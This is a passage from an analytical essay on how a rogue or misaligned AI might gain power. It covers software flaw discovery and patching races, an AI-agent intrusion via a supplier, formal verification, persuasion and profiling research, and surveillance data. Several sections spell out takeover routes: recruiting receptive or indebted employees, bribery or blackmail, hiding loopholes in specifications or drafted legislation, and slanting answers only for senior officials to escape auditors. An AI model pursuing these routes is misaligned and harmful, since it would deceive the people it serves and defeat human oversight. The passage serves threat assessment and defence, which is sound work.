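Defenders can start first, because a company can search its own program before anyone outside has a copy. But defenders have to find nearly every flaw, while an attacker needs only one, so a tool that finds 85% of flaws is excellent for attack but inadequate for defense. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that is left. If the company removes 85 of them, the attacker still has a 79% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If it removes 99, the chance is 10%.

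This assumes that the flaws an attacker finds are independent of the ones the company found. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the 15 that remain are mostly ones the model can't detect. A shared tool therefore favours a defender who uses it first and fixes what it finds. The danger comes from attackers with a better model, and from flaws that defenders know about but haven't fixed.

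The American defence research agency DARPA tested how well AI could find and repair software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code and wrote repairs without human help. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) in the final and repaired 43 (61%). A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java but none of the six in C, a language common in operating systems and other basic software.

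The percentages combine all the teams' results, so no single system necessarily did as well. They are also old for this field, and today's models would probably score higher. The contest also ended once a system had written a repair, a limitation that better models don't remove. Nobody had to persuade a busy maintainer to accept the repairs to planted flaws, or a hospital to install them.

### Checking and repairing them

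Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows what happens after discovery. Since April 2026 Anthropic has given selected companies and researchers access to its strongest models so that they can look for flaws in important software. It also searches open-source programs itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
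| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired in a released version | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside review, so some may be mistaken.

By this count, maintainers have repaired about 12% of what Anthropic reported. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares these with 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, which makes about 4% fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that the 629 include every released repair, even if the maintainer never answered the report, so the 12% is the better measure of repairs. It also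 points out that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain the company's sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

Neither percentage shows how many flaws maintainers will eventually repair, because nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries were less than two months old. The trend is more informative. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of repairs for 97, or 6%. Between then and November, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three repairs a day. The repaired share doubled, but the number of reported flaws awaiting repair tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. These counts leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair.

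Anthropic says human review is what limits it at this stage, and that it knows of real flaws it has not had time to report. If maintainers do the checking instead, the work moves to people who may be volunteers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Poireault, Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 of them by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

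One project's experience shows the harm a wrong report can do, but not how often the reports are wrong. Cornelißen's much smaller project also uses AI to search open-source software, but it checks each finding before reporting it and supplies evidence. It has reported 120 flaws, and 80% now have fixes. This suggests that many maintainers will act if somebody else checks the findings first. AI could increasingly do this checking by demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited.

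Delay is dangerous because other people, including attackers, can find the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix them first.

A company can repair its own products without having to persuade a volunteer to fix them. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 covered 1,415 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Attackers had already exploited only one of them. The increase shows that a large company can fix many more flaws than it used to. It doesn't show whether Microsoft is close to clearing an old backlog or has only discovered how bad its code was, or how many customers installed the update.

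Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Whether software then becomes safe depends on the new code. If developers add 1,000 flaws each year and remove 20% of the existing ones, the total settles at 5,000, where removals equal additions. If AI raises the removal rate to 80%, the total falls to 1,250. But if AI also helps developers write four times as much code with as many flaws per line, the total returns to 5,000. Buterin's hope that serious flaws become rare therefore depends on developers catching them before release.

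### Publishing and installing the repair

Attackers can find a flaw in a program by comparing the repaired version with the old one. If the new version checks the length of a file name and the old version doesn't, the old version probably mishandles long names. Google's researchers told Greig (2026, *Google*) that attackers may be using AI to automate these comparisons.

Announcing a flaw has a similar effect. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, and then set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks began within a day and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 in 23 days. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so a few determined attackers were enough to produce them all.

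*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the announcement of a serious flaw and its exploitation. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company found organisations take a median of 87 days to install the fix for a flaw that attackers are exploiting. If organisations install fixes at a steady rate, about 98% of the affected systems are still vulnerable after three days and 95% after a week.

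This comparison probably makes the race look worse than it usually is. Rapid7's average covers 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in one quarter. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which tracks many more flaws, found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. On that measure, attackers and patching teams are roughly equally fast, but attackers are getting faster. Moody's data date from February 2026, so patching teams may have become faster too.

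AI has cut the time it takes to develop a patch much more than the time it takes to deploy one. But organisations can deploy patches faster when they have to. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, and tells them to check whether an intruder has already got in.

### What the totals show

VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

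When the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady, the number exploited grows with the total. That share comes to 1,363 exploited flaws so far in 2026, about twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total. Other lists also show increases, but smaller ones. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while the number of published flaws rose 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher.

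The 1.4% is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published but not the number exploited. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of the increase comes from clearing backlogs and from examining software that people had largely ignored. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the newest flaws, which lowers the share. The catalogues can include only attacks that somebody noticed.

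Still, attacks have not increased as much as discoveries of software flaws. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and that people still chose the targets. This is reassuring about today's criminals, but it is weaker evidence about a rogue AI, which would not have to learn new methods or pay anyone for access to a hacking model.

### Getting in through a supplier

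An organisation that repairs its own code quickly can still be vulnerable through software it buys. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents did not reach its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

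The two companies agree that the intrusion happened but disagree about how serious it was and whether it was proper. Anthropic has some of the world's best tools for finding flaws, and they did not close this route. If a company uses 50 outside products, each with an independent 2% chance of having a flaw that an intruder can use, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 64%, however good the company's own code is. The case is more encouraging about keeping systems separate within a company. If Anthropic's account is right, entering its business systems was not enough to reach the weights, although nobody has said whether the agents tried.

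### Proving that software has no flaws

Repairing flaws one at a time never shows how many are left. A proof can show that there are none of a particular kind. Developers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. They then prove something of this form:

for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *P* describes the inputs the program has to handle, *f*(*x*) is what the program does with an input *x*, and *Q* describes acceptable behaviour. For security, *P* should include every input that an attacker could send. A small separate program, the proof checker, examines each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Testing cannot replace the proof, because even a function that takes one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 580 years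 to try them all.

A proof holds against any attacker, as Peterson and colleagues argued, so proofs could favour defenders permanently. The obstacle has been the labour required. The developers of seL4, their main example, spent about 20 person-years on proofs for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, proofs for the code in DARPA's final would take more than 100,000 person-years.

AI is well suited to reducing this cost, since the checker accepts or rejects each attempt automatically and the AI can keep trying. People don't have to trust the AI, because a proof that a sound checker accepts is valid even if a misaligned system wrote it. This partly answers Kokotajlo's fear that hostile superintelligences would sabotage the defences they design. Ruthenis's warning about errors in the checker still applies, which is a good reason to keep the checker small.

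The specification is harder to delegate. Most of the flaws Anthropic has publicly described are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. A rule against that is fairly easy to state and applies to almost every program. But one of the other flaws let strangers bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator permissions. Ruling that out requires correctly stating who may do what, which differs from program to program.

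A specification can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output be smaller than the item before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI trying to create a way into a system could leave out a condition like this and then give a valid proof that the program meets the specification.

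Hardware is a separate weakness. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a set of flaws in processors that save time by guessing which instructions they will need and running them early. This leaves traces that can reveal secrets through tiny differences in timing, even if the program never outputs them. A proof that does not cover timing does not rule this out. People remain a weakness too, since even a perfectly correct login system admits a thief who has the right password.

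### Three levels of attacker

An AI near human ability would probably rely on published flaws and stolen passwords, as criminals do. Defenders have good prospects against it where they install patches promptly. They don't have to patch everything at once, because *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. AI tools can therefore make the most important targets safer, but the attacker would still have little trouble finding a neglected clinic or small business to hide in.

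An AI somewhat above human level could find flaws that nobody has published, so it matters whether defenders had a comparable model first. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that their head start over open-weight models is now four to seven months, down from six to ten. By Moody's figure, installing about half of the repairs takes 87 days, which leaves defenders one to four months to find, check and repair the flaws. Attackers at this level will probably gain more than defenders for a while, unless installation becomes much faster. If the attacker is the most capable model, defenders have no head start.

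A superintelligence would presumably find flaws that every other tool had missed, so ordinary repairs would not keep it out. Mathematical proofs that software meets its specification could protect the software they cover, but a superintelligence would look for a way around them through the chips, the specifications, a supplier or an employee. Using such verified software in power stations and weapons could still block some of its quickest routes of attack, if people finish the work before a superintelligence exists and check the specifications for themselves.

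## How well do profiling and persuasion tools work?

An AI that can't find a flaw in a power station's software could look for an engineer willing to let it in. It would need to profile the engineer, choose a message that fits the profile, and change what the engineer does. A tool can be good at profiling people and still be useless for changing what they do, but people who sell or fear these tools often treat the three abilities as one.

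### From Facebook likes to Cambridge Analytica

The best-known study of profiling, by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, appeared in 2015. More than 86,000 Facebook users had taken a 100-question personality test. The researchers used a computer to predict each person's scores from the pages they had liked, and compared its predictions with ratings by friends. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the computer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the test scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. The computer needed about 10 likes to be more accurate than a work colleague and about 300 to be more accurate than a spouse.

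Beating a friend is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose an advertiser uses the predictions to divide people into a more extraverted and a less extraverted half. If the scores follow a bell curve and *r* is the correlation, the share of people who land in the correct half is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

That comes to 69% for the computer, 66% for the friends and 50% for a coin toss.

In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested whether advertisements persuade more people when they match the audience's personality, using campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. For example, they wrote separate advertisements for extraverts and introverts and aimed them at people whose likes suggested either trait. Matching advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that didn't match.

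Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to the advertisements. Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw them, and it favours people it predicts will respond. Those who saw a matching advertisement might therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the match. Matz and colleagues replied that such differences were very unlikely to explain their results, but this explanation is hard to rule out without random assignment.

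Even if matching works, errors in the profiles use up much of the benefit. Let *a* be the chance that a profile is right, *g* the gain from a matching message compared with a generic one, and *h* the loss from a mismatched one. The average gain is then

*ag* − (1 − *a*)*h*.

If *a* is 69% and a mismatch does as much harm as a match does good, the average gain is 38% of the gain from perfect profiles. If a mismatch does twice as much harm, the average gain falls to 7%.

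The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica promised its clients all three abilities. It bought data that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected through a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected in all. Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million American voters, combined it with voter rolls and consumer records, and gave each voter predicted scores for personality and political leaning.

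The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), reconstructed these methods from seized servers, laptops and more than 300,000 documents. It found that they relied mostly on well-known algorithms from free software libraries. The models had some success with people whose data the company had used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public. The ICO also found that the company's only involvement in the UK's referendum on EU membership was some early work with one party's membership data.

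Investigators could not establish which campaigns, if any, used Kogan's data, and they did not try to measure whether anyone voted differently. The case therefore shows how easily a company can assemble profiles of millions of people, but it provides very little evidence about whether such profiles help persuade them.

### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

Language models let researchers test the second ability properly, by giving the same persuader personal data in some conversations and withholding it in others. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment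 and political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had this information, people's odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view were 81% higher than after a debate with a human who lacked it. This means that when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the information, GPT-4 did not clearly beat the humans. Humans did no better with the information than without it.

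Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but their *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with the data, with a plausible range from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment is therefore compatible with personal data helping a great deal or not at all.

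*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) narrows the range with a much larger study. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some models received a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others had extra training on conversations that came with such data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. None of these methods added as much as one point to the change in agreement.

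| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |

The number of checkable claims a model made in the conversation mattered most for persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points on average, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% under average conditions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

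The method in the fourth row made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, which was then among the leading commercial models. This could make it harder to keep persuasive AI in a few hands.

Smaller studies of tailoring have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages about controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in the second of two experiments but not in the first. Appeals based on a wrong profile consistently did worse than generic ones, so the loss *h* in the formula does occur.

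Part of the disagreement is probably due to chance. A study of 900 people is too small to detect an effect of 0.43 points, and a small study can easily produce a large estimate by luck. The format also matters, because people say what they care about in a conversation, so the AI can adapt to them without a profile. An advertiser has only one chance to suit the reader. A profile should therefore add less to a chat than to an advertisement.

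The profiles in these experiments also contained little personal information. Knowing that someone is a 45-year-old woman with a degree would not help a persuader much in an argument about school uniforms. None of the experiments told the AI about a person's debts, private grudges or medical history, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow an experiment that exploited such information. The small average effect of demographic data is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help.

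### From opinions to actions

The third ability, changing what people do, is the one a takeover would need. Elections are one place to look for it. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chats raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is more than the average political advertisement achieves. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that similar chats before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections moved people roughly 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less.

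Few of the Americans changed their minds about whom to vote for. Someone who rates Harris at 90 and Trump at 10 can move four points toward Trump and still vote for Harris. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, which may have made them warier.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly. AI models talked with British adults for about seven minutes and asked them to sign a real petition, which required a name and an email address. The share who signed was higher than among people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

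The researchers found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Facts and evidence changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in studies of charitable giving, where changes to an AI's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect what they gave. A persuasion score based on opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI could get somebody to act.

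Nobody has shown that an effect measured on acts such as signing a petition carries over to acts such as letting an intruder into a control room. Signing a petition takes a minute and puts nothing at risk, while an engineer who lets an intruder in could be fired or imprisoned.

Today's models are already more persuasive in writing than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI was still more persuasive after the debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, the AI was more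 than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came from volume and speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. So superhuman persuasion exists in a narrow sense, but it is far from the ability to control what people believe.

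### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Sotala and *Risks from AI persuasion* describe a different danger, which comes from an assistant that people already use and trust. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came much closer to testing it.

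Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and an app, and had people use it for four weeks to get to know it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against its user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version for the eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

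| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The first effect is tiny compared with how widely people's opinions vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. The change of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

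Hidden persuasion failed partly because the assistant rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even though the researchers had picked a subject that touches on jobs and money and had added features to encourage talk about economics.

But the arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received at least one, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but did not change their minds any more. The models' ability does not explain this, since the same two were very persuasive about basic income when another group discussed it with them directly. A passing mention is a weak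 argument, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The users were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, which could limit a bolder campaign. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found that it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased.

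These results are evidence against the fear that a company, or an AI inside one, could easily shift a whole population's politics with a secret instruction. They are weaker evidence against the fear of inherited trust, because the users had the assistant for only four weeks and rated their trust in it at only 3.4 out of 5 on average. Users who trusted it seemed to change their views more than those who didn't (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference may be due to chance. Someone who has taken an assistant's advice for five years and gets all their news from it is in a different position, and no experiment has lasted long enough to include such a person.

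### How long the effects last

Much of the persuasive effect wears off within weeks. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third remained. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, their chatbot praised social media, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

A persuader who can repeat a conversation does not need its effect to last. If the effect shrinks steadily to 40% of its original size in a month, about 81% of it survives each week. Weekly conversations that each added the same amount would then build up to about five times the effect of one (1 ÷ 0.19). Real people would probably tire of the arguments long before that. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was accumulating, but nobody has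 tested this with open, detailed conversations.

How long persuasion lasts also matters less when the persuader wants a single act. A voter has to stay persuaded until election day, but an official has to stay persuaded only until they sign an order. By the time they regret signing it, the order may already have had its intended effect.

### What profilers may already have

Inferring people's traits has become much easier since 2015. Cambridge Analytica needed a quiz, hundreds of thousands of volunteers and a model built for the purpose, whereas a general language model can infer traits from what someone has written. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that such models could guess the location, income and sex of Reddit users from ordinary posts, with up to 85% accuracy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues showed that AI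 agents with internet access could identify the people behind some pseudonymous accounts. An AI looking for a discontented engineer could therefore start with anonymous complaints on a forum and identify who wrote them.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, suggest that it is already compiling such profiles of powerful people. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, revealed them in 2025. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the documents show profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The Record reports that GoLaxy collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses generative AI to write messages tailored to those profiles.

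The material on Taiwan seems more detailed. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) mentions profiles of more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts and charts of government institutions that record their political leanings, attitude to China and GPS coordinates. It adds that GoLaxy's active operations appear to have stayed within the Indo-Pacific region.

GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Vanderbilt has since released them as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. If they are genuine, they are good evidence that somebody wants to influence individual politicians and has gathered the data to try, but not that any politician changed position as a result. Cambridge Analytica's marketing material is a reason for caution about persuasion companies' claims about their own abilities.

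Chatbot companies hold more intimate data than either firm collected. Character.AI, where people talk with invented companions, went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its platform and users' chats up for sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the objections of 42 attorneys general. They said the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data links each chat to a user's profile and includes internet addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

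The opening offer in Character.AI's auction was $10 million, from a company formed the day before it bid, and the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). In early December, Character.AI announced a winning bid of over $32 million, which still needs court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It said the buyer would not receive minors' accounts and data but would receive other users' data.

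At that price, which includes the whole business, each remaining American account costs about $1.70. There is no sign that the buyer plans to manipulate anyone, but the sale shows that a rogue AI's human ally might be able to buy intimate data legally instead of stealing it. Some of the people who wrote those chats will one day run power stations or sit in parliaments. Months of chats in which someone describes their fears also contain much more detail than the six facts GPT-4 had in the debates, though nobody has tested how much more persuasive that detail would make an AI.

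### Winning over a few key people

The average effect of a persuasion tool shows how well it would serve an election campaign, which has to influence millions of people slightly, but it is a poor guide to whether a rogue AI could use the tool to get a password, since that requires influencing one person strongly. If one employee in 500 would help an intruder, an experiment on a random sample would find an average effect close to zero, but a company with 1,000 employees would have about two such people.

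For this kind of task, a profile's main use may be in deciding whom to approach. Suppose an AI contacts employees one at a time until somebody agrees to help or somebody reports it. If *p* is the chance that a person agrees and *r* is the chance that a person who refuses makes a report, the AI finds a helper first with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

With invented figures:

| Situation | Agree when asked | Refusers who report it | AI finds a helper first |
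|---|---|---|---|
| AI picks people at random | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| AI writes better messages | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| AI picks people with a good profiling tool | 20% | 10% | 71% |
| The same tool, but most people are alert | 20% | 50% | 33% |

Making every message 50% more persuasive helps an AI only a little. It gains far more from finding people who are already receptive, even though this makes nobody easier to persuade. The petition experiments are consistent with this, since the AI got most of its extra signatures from people who already agreed with the cause. An AI might do best to look for someone who already shares its goal or already hates their employer. The studies that found personal data added almost nothing to persuasion could not have detected this advantage, because the researchers chose whom the AI would try to persuade.

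The last row suggests a cheap defence. In this example, an organisation more than halves the AI's chances by making it easy for people to report a strange request without being blamed, even if it knows nothing about how the AI persuades.

Short chats with paid strangers are only weak evidence of how easily key people could be persuaded, and could overstate or understate it. Officials and engineers are harder targets in some ways. They know their subject, have colleagues to consult, and may need a second person's approval to act. They also have little time. A minister is unlikely to read a dozen 300-word replies, and the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to be as brief as they were.

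In other ways they are easier. An AI can spend months on one person, trying different approaches and learning from each answer, which no experiment has allowed. It could also skip argument and offer a bribe, threaten to reveal a secret, or pretend to be someone the target obeys. The Cipher Brief reports that somebody used fake recordings of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on foreign ministers and government officials. A forged instruction from a superior doesn't have to change anyone's opinions, so research on opinions can't show how well it works.

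Some powerful people have also started to bring their decisions to chatbots. Members of Congress and their staff use them to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). This removes the main obstacle in the eight-week experiment, which was that ordinary users seldom raised a subject that let the assistant make its case. A congressional aide who asks for an amendment on AI regulation has already raised a subject that a misaligned AI would care about. The AI wouldn't have to persuade the aide, because it could leave a loophole in the draft that might go unnoticed.

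Narrow targeting is also harder to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. That works against a campaign aimed at everyone. If the assistant slanted its answers only for 20 senior officials, an auditor with an ordinary account would see nothing wrong. Auditors would have to examine the officials' own conversations, or the officials would need a second, independent AI to check important advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that a misaligned AI could also use persuasion on its auditors.

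All of these experiments used models far below superintelligence. If the trend in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' data continued, a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3 points to a conversation's effect, and there may be a limit to how far anyone can move a stranger's opinion in ten minutes. But the trend describes how well a model argues for a position someone else chose. A superintelligence would also choose whom to persuade, when to do it, what to ask for and what lies to tell, and the experiments did not measure the effects of any of those choices.

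## What can surveillance systems see, and who could seize them?

An AI that wins over an engineer has to contact that person and probably pay them. Phone companies and banks routinely record contacts and payments, so investigators might find the engineer even if they can't find the AI. But an AI that got hold of the same records could use them to choose which engineer to approach.

### Systems that watch people

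Face-recognition software compares the faces in a video with a list of photographs. Many governments buy it and related surveillance tools from abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies 215. For example, Huawei sold a "safe city" system to Laos in 2015, and the German company Bosch equipped the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao in 2018.

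Watching the footage used to be the most expensive part of video surveillance. Police have mostly looked at recordings after somebody reported a crime, but Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AI to analyse camera feeds continuously. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also describes the falling cost of watching footage, and warns that digital authoritarianism is spreading even in the United States and Western Europe.

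A rogue AI has no face for cameras to recognise. Cameras could film a technician carrying a drive out of a data centre, but probably no one would notice unless they already had a reason to look.

Governments also intercept communications. In the United States, a 1994 law, CALEA, requires phone companies to design their networks so that officials with legal authority can listen in. Officials can also record which numbers a phone calls or receives calls from, without listening to the calls. These records might show that six power-station employees had all started talking to the same unknown number. A careful AI would use a different number for each employee, and encryption would hide what it said.

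Some of the data is for sale. American intelligence agencies buy commercial data, which can include phone locations, according to a report that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence declassified in 2023. Location data exposes places as well as people. In 2018 journalists and researchers noticed that a map published by the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs there. The phones of a few hundred builders could expose an unannounced data centre in the same way, and purchase records could show who paid for its generators.

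Platforms that join these records reveal more than any single source. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examines an app that police in Xinjiang used with such a platform. The platform drew on checkpoints, phones and personal files, and flagged people for reasons including unusual electricity use.

Joining separate records can narrow a search to a few people. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, one in a thousand can operate a critical system such as a power grid, and one in a thousand received a large unexplained payment this month. Each list has 50,000 names, but if the two traits are unrelated, only about 50 people are on both lists, few enough for investigators to interview them all.

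Now suppose one adult in 20 is badly in debt. An intruder who matched the debtors with the people who operate critical systems would find 2,500 possible recruits. The intruder would use the same platform as the investigators and could search it earlier, because the debts exist before any suspicious payment.

### Records of chips, buildings and electricity

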